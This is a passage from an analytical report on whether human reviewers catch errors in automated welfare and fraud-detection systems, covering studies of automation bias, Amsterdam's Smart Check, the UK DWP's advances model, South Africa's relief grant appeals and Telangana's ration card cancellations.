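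That asymmetry is a problem for welfare, where a false fraud flag overstates risk. The Allegheny workers were good at correcting scores that understated risk, but much less good at correcting scores that overstated it. They also had the advantages of being able to open the original records and having learned the job before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether staff hired later would do as well.

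### Advice that matches a prejudice

Reviewers may also trust a system more when its advice matches what they already think of a group. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination in hiring and lending. The same team describes the experiment in a full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), and a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

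Researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more for choosing well. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back. About a third of the professionals chose without advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" model that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

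Neither the fair model nor the discriminatory one had much influence on the professionals. Even when a model graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by following the advice. They followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one.

This weak influence still changed who lost out. The professionals favoured women over men without advice but favoured men with the generic model, and Italian applicants also did worse with that model. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the bias by nationality, and the warning about discrimination did not stop the professionals from discriminating.

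Gaudeul and colleagues call the general pattern "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to take useful advice from software. They also conclude that participants overrode the fair model to suit their own prejudices. Their figures support a weaker version of that claim. Participants' stated preferences affected their choices to the same degree with the fair model, the generic model or no model, although the generic model also introduced bias of its own.

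The team then interviewed 13 of the participants, who generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. Benefits officials might behave similarly, but unlike recruiters, who have to choose between two people, they can pay every claimant who qualifies.

An earlier set of Dutch experiments tested both deference and prejudice. In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2021), participants played members of a school board who had to let one of three teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a written evaluation and a score predicting future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. Some read that an algorithm had produced the score, while others read that human consultants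 had.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias, which they defined as trusting an algorithm more than a human expert, in their first two experiments with 1,509 members of the public. About 11% of participants followed the score whether it came from an algorithm or from consultants, while around 80% dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. Benefits reviewers rarely have comparable evidence to weigh against a fraud flag, such as a colleague's written opinion that the claimant is honest.

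The second experiment also varied the name of the teacher with the lowest score. Participants of Dutch descent followed the score 12.3% of the time when she had a Moroccan-sounding name and 8.6% when she had a typical Dutch one. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. They found it whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. The evidence is fairly weak, since the difference is significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the expected direction.

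The third experiment produced the opposite result. Among 1,345 civil servants, 4.8% followed the algorithm and 8.6% followed the human experts. Those of Dutch descent were also less likely to follow a low score for the teacher with the Moroccan-sounding name. The survey ran in February 2021, weeks after the childcare benefits scandal brought down the government. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal made officials wary of algorithms and of discrimination. Their explanation is plausible, because officials who had not known that public bodies use algorithms showed no significant distrust of them. If it is right, reviewers' vigilance depends partly on recent news and may fade.

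Real decisions in American courts show a pattern similar to the one in the experiment with the public. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail hearings in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. An agency that only counted overrides would have taken these overrides as evidence of active human oversight.

### What the reviewers could check

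The studies differ in how much evidence people had besides the system's advice. This difference may explain more of the results than people's trust in computers does.

| Study | Field | Evidence apart from the advice | Response to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gosciak and colleagues | Food stamp advice | Their own knowledge | Wrong suggestions halved accuracy |
| Magesh and colleagues | Unemployment insurance | The claim and the employer's reply | Edited most drafts and improved them |
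| Grimon and Mills | Child protection | The new allegation | Used the score without simply following it |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Child protection | The call and the original records | Corrected many scores that were too low, fewer that were too high |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Hiring and lending | Only the facts that the model had used | Choices shifted towards the model's bias |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Teachers' contracts | A written evaluation | Most rejected the score |

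People who had a separate source of information usually resisted bad advice or improved on the system's output. The Los Angeles caseworkers had only their memory, and the recruiters and bankers saw only facts the model had already used, so their corrections could hardly be better than guesses. Access to separate information may explain the difference, but this is a hypothesis because the studies also differ in their tasks, participants and stakes, and none deliberately varied the amount of evidence. It fits the experience of the Serbian social workers, who had only records to go on.

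None of these experiments tested an official deciding whether to confirm a fraud flag, which is the decision that matters most to claimants. False accusations can do serious harm. According to Magesh and colleagues, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency introduced in 2013 to identify fraudulent claims falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000. That total does not show how reviewers behaved, because it does not separate accusations made by the software alone from those an employee had checked.

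### Why people accept a wrong answer

One reason is that reviewers who think the system knows more than they do may defer to it, even when they would have defended their answer against a colleague. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. Among the Los Angeles caseworkers, those with more years in the job scored only slightly better.

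Disagreeing with a system also takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The task did not involve welfare, but the finding supports the concern about benefits software that makes a flag easier to confirm than to dismiss.

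De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research, much of it on pilots, which found that people rely more on automated advice when they are hurried or the task is complex. Both conditions apply in a benefits office with a backlog. The same research found that people rely less on such advice when they expect to answer for their decisions.

Accountability can also work against claimants if, as in Poland, staff have to answer for a decision only when they disagree with the system. A low override rate (the share of the system's outputs that reviewers change) might then mean that the software is accurate or that staff are afraid to disagree with it.

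Some of the experimental evidence probably exaggerates how easily professionals defer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four of the latter used experts doing tasks similar to their own work. Five of the nine used paid online participants who knew little about the task, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend, and had no stake in it, so they had little reason to read carefully.

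Benefits officials know their work, but they do not always have a reason to read carefully. In the Los Angeles experiment, 37% of the caseworkers failed a question that checked whether they were paying attention. The researchers kept them in the main results because they thought distracted caseworkers better reflected normal working conditions. An agency should probably assume that some of its own reviewers will be distracted too.

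### How often officials err without a system

A reviewer or system that makes mistakes may still be better than the alternative. Officials who decide without software also get many cases wrong. Magesh and colleagues cite a federal figure that 44% of food stamp refusals in the United States are incorrect. The figure comes from a table of "case and procedural" errors, so it may include refusals in which the agency reached the right result but broke a procedural rule. They also cite error estimates of 20–40% for the US Department of Labor's workers' compensation system, though these date from 2008 or earlier.

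The 49% score of the unaided Los Angeles caseworkers is less bad than it looks, because the test was hard by design. The researchers based the questions on mistakes that government eligibility workers had made, and the caseworkers said that only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. Still, those mistakes came from real cases, and the eligibility workers who made them had more training in food stamps than the caseworkers did.

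Child protection staff make serious errors too. Grimon and Mills calculate that most children confirmed as victims for the first time in California had an earlier report that nobody investigated. In the Colorado trial, teams without the score investigated Black children much more often than other children, even after the researchers allowed for differences in risk. Teams with the score investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. The software may have corrected a human bias, but only about 4% of the children in the trial were Black, so the result needs confirming elsewhere.

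Officials also disagree with one another. Magesh and colleagues write that the result of an American benefits claim can depend on who handles it. Two of the adjudicators in their trial said that the model often suggested topics they would have missed. When they worked without the model, the quality team clearly preferred other adjudicators' drafts to theirs, but when they used it the gap disappeared. Two people are too few to prove much, but the finding suggests that an average across officials can hide the main benefit, because the tool may help claimants whose cases go to weaker officials even if it does nothing for skilled ones.

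In the Los Angeles results, caseworkers gained most from advice on the questions they knew least about, where they were also least able to notice a mistake. An agency that gives its newest staff a tool to bring them up to standard should not also count on them to catch the tool's errors.

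## Testing whether human review corrects errors

An agency has to test its reviewers on its own claims, because they may not behave like the participants in an experiment. The override rate is the figure the agency is most likely to have already, but it is weak evidence of whether reviewers catch the right errors.

### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose a system flags 10,000 claims, and a reviewer must confirm each flag before payment stops. Of these flags, 3,000 are correct and 7,000 are false. A careful team of reviewers overrides 60% of the false flags (4,200) and 10% of the correct ones (300). It overrides 4,500 flags in all, or 45%, and wrongly stops payment on 2,800 claims.

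Another team clears 45% of the flags at random. It has the same override rate, but it leaves 3,850 wrong decisions in place and misses 1,350 real errors. A team that approves almost every flag, clearing 5% of the correct ones and 5% of the incorrect ones, leaves 6,650 wrong decisions in place.

| Reviewers | Override rate | Wrong adverse decisions | Real errors missed | Share of upheld flags that are false |
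|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 45% | 2,800 | 300 | 51% |
| Random | 45% | 3,850 | 1,350 | 70% |
| Near-automatic | 5% | 6,650 | 150 | 70% |

Before review, 70% of the flags were false. If 70% of the upheld flags are also false, the reviewers have not separated true flags from false ones, however many they overrode. The careful team did better, but 51% of its suspensions are still wrong.

If the agency has other evidence that many flags are false, a very low override rate suggests that reviewers may be missing them. A high override rate suggests a problem with the software. According to the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until its designers have fixed it. By that standard, the careful team's 45% override rate is a reason to improve the flags.

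The checklist suggests tracking an error detection rate alongside the override rate. In the example, the careful team's detection rate is 60%, the share of false flags it clears. To calculate this rate, an agency has to find out which flags were false.

### Four ways to find the errors

The most direct method is an independent second review. The agency draws a random sample of flags, both upheld and dismissed, and gives them to experienced officials who see neither the score nor the first reviewer's decision. These officials need to contact claimants and employers, because an outdated record can mislead them just as it can mislead the first reviewer. They will make mistakes too, so two of them should decide each case separately. If they disagree on a fifth of the cases, their decisions are not reliable enough to measure the first reviewers' accuracy.

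A sample of a few hundred cases can be enough. At the usual 95% confidence level, the number of cases needed to estimate a proportion *p* to within a margin *m* is 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*². For a clearance rate of 60% and a margin of five percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.0025, or about 369 cases. All 369 must be known false flags. Since 70% of the flags in the example are false, the agency would have to re-examine about 530 to find them. At 90 minutes each, the time allowed earlier for a proper review, this would take each of the two officials roughly half a year.

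The agency needs more cases to measure results for separate groups of claimants. The EDPS gives 10% as an example of a sampling rate for decision logs, which here would mean 1,000 flags. A minority with 5% of those flags would have only about 35 false ones, so the margin of error for that group would be about 16 percentage points either way. The agency should sample more cases from small groups so that it can tell whether reviewers protect them as well as everyone else.

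Planted test cases take less work because the agency already knows the answers. It adds invented or altered files to the ordinary queue and records how accurately and quickly reviewers respond. The EDPS would allow this only where it does not affect real people or make reviewers perform worse. Some of the planted flags should be right, or reviewers will learn to dismiss anything that looks like a test. The method covers only errors that somebody has already thought of, so an agency that had never questioned income averaging would not have planted a case to test it.

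A comparison group shows whether the software and its reviewers do better together than officials alone. The agency randomly assigns some claims to officials who work without the system, then compares wrong refusals, missed errors and waiting times. It should keep this group after launch, because the claimants and the software will change. The EDPS also recommends occasionally testing staff without the system, which shows whether they can still do the work unaided.

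### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's test of a welfare model is one of the best documented. City staff used to screen applications for social assistance and pass doubtful ones to an investigator, who could request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city built Smart Check to take over the screening, hoping to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. An investigator would still decide what, if anything, was wrong.

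Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that used 15 pieces of information, none explicitly about gender or racial background, and sent applications scoring above 0.56 to an investigator. The city trained it on past investigations, in which staff had labelled more than half the applicants as worth investigating, whereas staff flagged only about 7% in ordinary screening. The city admitted that the labels were also partly subjective.

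The developers had to decide what would count as bias. The original model's results show how much depends on that choice.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 26% | 44% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 40% | 33% |

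The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the last measure was more about efficiency than about the effect on vulnerable groups.

Before letting the model affect anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications without consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch citizens were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly selected, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The existing human screening had different biases. It wrongly selected women more often than men and, if anything, non-Dutch applicants slightly less often than Dutch ones.

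To correct the model, the developers gave more weight in training to past cases of Western applicants whom staff had found worth investigating and non-Western applicants whom staff had cleared, and less to the opposite cases. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which nobody had tried to correct, grew. Lighthouse Reports points out that such trade-offs between measures are mathematically unavoidable when the groups actually differ in how often an investigation is justified.

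The city also consulted the Participatieraad, a council that represents people on social assistance. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council raised concerns about bias and personal data and named variables that could lead to discrimination, and the developers made changes before the pilot.

From June to August 2023, the model screened every new application, and its flags now led to real investigations. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that one would find a problem barely changed. Lighthouse Reports suspects the threshold was too low, which the city could have fixed easily, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

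Amsterdam had also lost its comparison group by giving the model every application, so it could no longer check whether staff would have done better on the same applications that summer. Having human screeners assess even a tenth of the applications would have provided some evidence.

The city announced in late November 2023 that it was shelving Smart Check. Sources disagree about why. Lighthouse Reports attributes the decision to the new bias. Openresearch.amsterdam says that the pilot "yielded positive results based on the chosen evaluation metrics" and that the project ended because the city council shared the Participatieraad's concerns. According to the Pulitzer Center, Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, had also believed that promising early results vindicated the approach. Lighthouse Reports' account of the pilot's performance is more convincing because it gives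 the figures. But the council may well have had objections that better results would not have answered.

Amsterdam was unusually open with the journalists. It gave them its code and documentation on request, ran their tests on its data, and shared totals for eight demographic groupings, but withheld individual records because of data protection law. When it re-ran parts of its analysis, it could not fully reproduce the earlier results, though Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers.

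These tests treated the investigator's verdict as the correct answer. They measured the software's flags thoroughly, but not how often investigators wrongly confirmed them.

### Britain's model for benefit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has the same gap in its evidence, and it relies more on its staff as a safeguard. Applicants for Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for working-age people, can ask for an advance to cover their bills until their first payment. Since May 2022, a machine learning model has scored these requests and sent the riskiest to an employee.

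The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, calls the human decision "the ultimate safeguard". Employees do not see the risk rating and are not told when the model has referred a request. They also review randomly chosen requests, including some that the model scored as low risk. Employees can't defer to the score because they don't know why they received a request, and the low-risk requests help the department find fraud that the model misses.

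The DWP found that staff confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often in the model's referrals as in the random sample. Confusingly, it says the sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that it drew the same fraction of each group or adjusted the result afterwards, because if half the sample were high-risk, the ratio could hardly exceed two, even if the low-risk half contained no fraud.

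The results by group were less reassuring. In the table below, a ratio of 1 would mean that both groups fared the same.

| Group | Compared with | Referral by the model | Refusal by staff after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Did not report one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

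The model referred people aged 55–65 at 2.8 times the rate of those aged 35–44, yet staff were much less likely to refuse the older group. Older claimants were therefore at least 2.8 times as likely to be checked and then approved. For non-UK nationals, the figure was at least 2.27. Under Amsterdam's chosen measure, this would have been a serious bias. The DWP instead checked whether groups with higher referral rates also had higher refusal rates. It accepted that this was not the case for older claimants and non-UK nationals, and decided to retrain the model while continuing to use it.

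The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment. Its best argument is that the harm is small. When staff approved a request that the model had flagged, the median delay was one day, and anyone refused can make another request. But the median does not show how long the slowest cases took, and people ask for advances because they cannot wait.

A more basic problem is that the DWP counted every refusal by an employee as a correct referral. If staff wrongly refused an honest request, the model's measured accuracy went up. Hiding the score prevents employees from deferring to the software, but it does not prevent their own mistakes or prejudice. The department could test for these by having other officials re-examine a random sample of refusals. Without that test, the fact that "a human always reviews the evidence" does not show that the reviews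 are accurate.

*Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), by the National Audit Office, Parliament's public spending watchdog, confirms that the model over-referred older claimants and non-UK nationals. It adds that the DWP could test only age, one of the nine characteristics protected by equality law, because too few flagged claimants had answered the optional questions about the others. The analysis therefore doesn't show whether the model treats disabled people or ethnic minorities fairly. The figures on reported illness are no substitute, as the department itself says. The estimated saving by then was £4.4 million.

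The DWP disclosed this much only under outside pressure. At first it left its fairness results out of its annual report and wrote only that they raised no "immediate concerns", according to the legal charity Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. It then released an analysis that was so heavily redacted that readers could not see which ages or nationalities it concerned, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Officials said the redactions were meant to stop people from gaming the system. The department promised to publish its bias analysis after a parliamentary committee found that it had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning" (Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*). The tables it published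 in July 2025 still give only ratios between groups, so readers cannot work out how many people the model wrongly referred.

Some critics have accepted part of the department's defence. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* describes the campaign group's three-year investigation with disabled people in Manchester, which it had expected to end in a legal challenge. Foxglove learned that caseworkers do not see the score and receive a random mix of cases, and concluded that the algorithm does not influence the outcome of their reviews. That seems fair about the caseworkers' judgement, but the score still influences whose requests are reviewed, and a claimant whose request is not reviewed cannot be wrongly refused at that stage.

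### A new model to choose whose claim to review

The selection of cases for review matters more in the DWP's newer project. Under Targeted Case Review, staff check whether people already on Universal Credit are receiving the right amount. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing an AI model to pick claims for these checks. The department again promised that staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that some claimants could be at a disadvantage.

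The programme is far larger than the tests in Amsterdam. The National Audit Office counted 1.15 million reviews between August 2022 and March 2025, with estimated savings of £581 million, or about £500 per review. In 2024–25, 20% of the reviewed claims were incorrect. The DWP found errors in 24% of a random sample of claims it checked for its annual statistics.

On those figures, the targeting looks worse than picking claims at random. The DWP objects that the two exercises are not comparable, because the random check counts any error over 10p while the reviews are meant to find larger ones. The objection is reasonable, so the new model needs a proper comparison. The department should give reviewers a mix of model-chosen and randomly chosen claims, apply the same definition of an error to both, and not tell reviewers which claims the model chose.

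In October 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals staff upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these numbers and said that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This may be true, since both the advances model and the new one send cases to staff for a check first. But the DWP had published some referral and refusal ratios for the advances model a year earlier and could have pointed to them.

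Counting wrong final decisions would also miss much of what a review does to people. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) describes a 64-year-old woman in Bristol who the DWP knew had a history of suicidal thoughts. A review that began in August 2024 ended with a demand for nearly £2,000, and the distress it caused led her to attempt suicide. The DWP opened another review less than three months after the first ended, although it is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews. In November 2026 it started another, which set off a severe panic attack, and days later it told her that there would be no more reviews.

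Her case is not evidence about the AI model, and staff could have decided every one of her reviews correctly without preventing the harm. A test of the new model should therefore record how often it selects the same person, how long each review lasts and how many reviews find nothing wrong. It should also include interviews with claimants. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) spoke to 22 people who had been through these reviews for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, which they describe as the first empirical study of the scheme. The department reviews hundreds of thousands of claims a year and could interview many more people.

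### Results that should stop a system

Amsterdam and the DWP both found that their models singled out some groups too often, but only Amsterdam stopped using its model. This is partly because a day's delay at the DWP is less serious than an investigator's visit in Amsterdam. But although the DWP treats any ratio outside 0.80–1.25 as notable, its assessment includes no level at which it would have to switch the model off. If an agency chooses the limit only after seeing the results, it will be tempted to choose one that the system passes.

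The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Reexamining benefit recipients* describes a stricter test by another Dutch municipality, which used a model to choose which recipients to re-examine. An employee always carried out the examination in the same way, however the person had been selected. The municipality then looked into whether the model's inputs could stand in for nationality or origin, as language skills might. It could not rule this out, so it stopped developing an improved version, even though it had not proved that the model discriminated.

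A benefits agency could write similar limits into its plans before launch. It should stop using a system for adverse decisions if:

- upheld flags turn out to be false about as often as flags in general, since the reviewers are then correcting nothing;
- a second review finds more wrong adverse decisions than the agency was prepared to accept;
- officials working without the system make no more mistakes and put claimants through fewer checks;
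- one group still faces far more needless checks after retraining, when the agency tests the model on new claims;
- the agency cannot produce the figures.

The second limit is the hardest to meet by relying on reviewers. Suppose the agency in the first example decides that no more than 5% of its suspensions may be wrong. The careful team upholds 2,700 correct flags, so it could uphold at most 142 false ones. It would have to clear 98% of the 7,000 false flags, compared with the 60% it clears now. Training is unlikely to raise the rate that far, so the agency would have to produce far fewer false flags.

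## Notice, explanation and appeal to a person

Even a well-tested system will refuse some eligible people. Many agencies rely on those people to object, and an official reviews a case only if someone disputes it. This is cheaper than reviewing every decision in advance, but it shifts work onto claimants, who have to notice the error, understand it and live without the money while they appeal. That may be acceptable for a small underpayment, but it is much riskier when someone is refused their only income.

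Article 70 of the International Labour Organization's Convention No. 102 (1952) gives every claimant the right to appeal the refusal of a benefit or its quality or quantity. States that ratify the convention need not offer an appeal if the claim was settled by a special social security tribunal that includes representatives of the people covered by the scheme. The convention does not say that a person must hear the appeal, presumably because only people could do so in 1952.

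Under the organisation's Recommendation No. 202 of 2012, which is soft law, appeal procedures should be "impartial, transparent, effective, rapid, accessible and inexpensive", and free for the applicant. For automated decisions, "effective" is the hardest requirement to satisfy, because an appeal that repeats the same check on the same data can be free, quick and impartial without ever correcting an error.

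### What a notice should contain

Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, list the reasons that South Africa's social security agency, SASSA, gave for refusing a relief grant. The most common was "alternative_income_source_identified". An applicant who reads this learns that the agency believes they have income, but not how much, from whom or when. A more useful notice might read:

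> A computer check refused your grant for March. Your bank told us that R900 came into your account that month, and the limit is R624. The check cannot show whose money it was. If it was a loan, or you were holding it for someone else, you have until 30 June to tell us, by phone or at any office. Thandi Nkosi, an appeals officer, can look at what you send and change the decision. You will have an answer by 14 July.

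The applicant now knows that a system was involved, which figure and rule it used, and where the figure came from. The notice also suggests what evidence would help and states who can change the result and by when. UNESCO's paragraph 38 and the Council of Europe's declaration call for much of this in general terms.

A risk score is harder to explain because no single rule produced it. In its February 2025 judgment on automated decisions, the EU's Court of Justice held that describing how different data would have changed the result may be a sufficient explanation, but that handing over a complex formula is not. A benefits agency could write, for example, "we would not have selected your claim if our records had shown one address instead of two". The claimant could then prove that the second address is out of date.

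The notice also has to reach the claimant. Howson and colleagues interviewed one applicant who had changed phone numbers since registering. Another had gone to an office to appeal and learned that the agency would send a message that only a smartphone could open. An agency should use a second channel, such as a letter or a printout at the office counter, and count the appeal period from the day the claimant receives the notice.

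### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults without work during the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people aged 18 to 59 who have less than R624 a month. About 8 million people receive it, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026).

Since April 2022, people have had to apply online. Software checks each applicant against government records on identity, tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and against bank data on how much money came into the applicant's account that month. If deposits exceed R624, the agency refuses the grant, regardless of whose money it was. One person in the survey by Howson and colleagues had received payments for clothes that their mother sewed for church members. Another had borrowed money to buy food for Christmas.

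In 2021, officials told a South African research unit that the employment data in the government records were one to two years old. The unit estimated that the checks wrongly rejected 35% of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. This was a rough calculation, not an audit, and it predates the current rules.

Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. In an article for Wits University, Gaffley attributes the fall to the new digital process. But the April regulations also cut the income limit from R595 to R350, so that process cannot account for the whole fall. The government raised the limit to R624 that August, after another court case.

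#### An appeal without new evidence

A refused applicant had 90 days to appeal, also online, to a tribunal of professionals from outside the agency. The regulations barred any evidence the applicant had not supplied with the original application, but the application form had no place to upload evidence. Howson and colleagues say that an appeal consisted only of rerunning the same automated checks. The person whose mother sewed clothes could not have explained the deposits to the tribunal.

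The government's lawyer described the process in similar terms in August 2026, as Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. Applicants learn why the agency refused them and can correct their details in the relevant database, which the tribunal then consults. This may help someone whose unemployment record is out of date, but it cannot help someone whose bank correctly reported a deposit that belonged to somebody else, because the bank's record has no error to correct.

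Westerdale reports in *Sassa turns down over 98% of more than 10 million SRD grant appeals* that the government approved about 112,000 of roughly 10 million appeals, or 1.1%, in one financial year. The official in charge of appeals credited better data checks and said most appellants now realised that appealing "may not yield positive results". The applicants' lawyer in the court case called a 99% refusal rate a "massive red flag".

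The success rate alone does not show which of them is right, because an appeal that repeats the first check will reject nearly everyone again, even if they are all eligible. The survey offers some independent evidence. The agency gave other income as the reason for 71% of its refusals of respondents, but by their own account only 24% of respondents had enough income to disqualify them. These figures do not give a national error rate, because the survey covered only poor people who had missed at least one of three monthly payments. The researchers also work for the Institute for Economic Justice, which brought the court case.

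#### The High Court's ruling

The institute and a campaign group, #PayTheGrants, won their case in the High Court of South Africa in January 2025 (*Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, 2025). Judge Leonard Twala noted that both sides accepted that the government databases were unreliable, and called it absurd to expect applicants to keep the government's own records up to date. The judge also described the bank check as a "blunt instrument", attributing the phrase to SASSA's own reports, and found that the state kept using both checks in order to exclude eligible people and save money.

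The National Treasury had argued that a wider appeal process could correct wrongful refusals. The government conceded that the existing process was too narrow, but the judge did not think a better one would be enough, because applicants would still have to wait too long. Westerdale reports that appellants may have to wait 90 days for a decision, by which time they have missed three payments, totalling R1,110.

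The High Court struck down the regulations that authorised the database and bank checks. It also ordered the government to accept applications at SASSA's offices, and limited "income" to money that people regularly receive from work, business or investments. It allowed new evidence on appeal by deleting the word "not" from the rule that appellants "may not" submit it. It did not order an official to decide every application.

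The ruling also covered the 10–15% of successful applicants who went unpaid each month. They could not appeal, because the agency had already decided in their favour. The court declared the failure to pay them unlawful and gave the agency four months to produce a plan.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The court had not given judgment by 25 November, when Damons reported that the delay was holding up plans for a permanent income support scheme. Documents described by Daily Maverick (2026) show that SASSA contracted six banks to run means tests from 1 March 2025 (five weeks after the ruling) until July 2027.

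#### Could people hear a million appeals a month?

The Treasury told the court that expanding the grant would cost up to an extra R139 billion a year (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). That cost is a reason for caution about a larger grant with more recipients, but it has little bearing on whether an appellant should be able to submit a bank statement.

The government's argument about staffing is harder to answer. Its lawyer said that the online system reaches 15 million people a month and that staff could never do the same. Reviewing only the appeals would still take a large staff, since the applicants' lawyer counted about a million a month. At ten minutes each, they would take about 167,000 hours a month, which would require about 1,300 full-time staff working 1,500 hours a year. At the 90 minutes allowed earlier for reviewing a fraud flag, the agency would need 12,000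 staff.

The practical answer is to reduce wrong refusals before anyone has to appeal. If the income check causes most refusals, as the survey suggests, SASSA could ask applicants about a deposit before it refuses them. Some would lie, so officials would have to check a sample of the answers. But the tribunal would have far fewer cases, so its members could consider evidence.

### Ration cards in Telangana

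In the Indian state of Telangana, the main failure was a lack of notice. Poor households need a ration card to get subsidised food, and since 2016 the state has used a system called Samagra Vedika to judge who is eligible. Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) explains that the system relies on "entity resolution", which uses machine learning to merge databases by identifying records that belong to the same person. Names and addresses vary between records, so a system that accepts loose matches will sometimes treat two people as one.

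The Pulitzer Center reports the case of a widow named Bee. Her late husband, Syed Ali, had pulled a rickshaw, but the system mistook him for a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. Officials could either accept the match or give reasons and evidence for rejecting it, and they accepted it. Asking Bee about the car would probably have exposed the mistake.

Telangana told a court that it had cancelled 1,861,171 ration cards since 2014, according to The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana's poor of food rations amid lockdown*. That count starts two years before the state began using Samagra Vedika, so the system may not account for all the cancellations. The magazine links them to a search for duplicates after the state added national identity numbers to its ration database. Matching people by identity number can also go wrong, but its errors need different remedies from Samagra Vedika's.

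Other counts differ widely. Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* gives 2.1 million cancelled cards, while Deccan Chronicle's *SM messages spark e-KYC panic* later reported 411,306 since the state's formation. The reports do not explain the gap, but an agency will struggle to find the people it has cut off if it cannot say how many there are.

An activist took the state to court for cancelling cards without giving cardholders a chance to be heard. The state's high court dismissed the case, but on 27 April 2022 the Supreme Court of India (2022) ordered field checks of the cancelled cards and required the state to respond quickly to any cardholder who complained. The judges told the state, "You cannot cancel before verification" (Chowdhury, 2022).

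The checks did find eligible households. Parasa, writing for the fact-checking company Logically, cites a newspaper report from December 2023 that officials had restored about 983 cards. It is unclear how many cards they had checked or whether the figure covers the whole state, so it can't be used as an error rate. In November 2023 the high court also found that two women who had sued with Bee's group were eligible for food, but they still had to wait for new cards, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*.

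A senior state official defended the system in South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*. The official said that it now filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, compared with 84% before. The official also said that staff personally checked cases where it had missed a genuine applicant, and that journalists had found only one such case. The 95% figure covers only spurious applications, so a system could reach it and still reject thousands of genuine ones.

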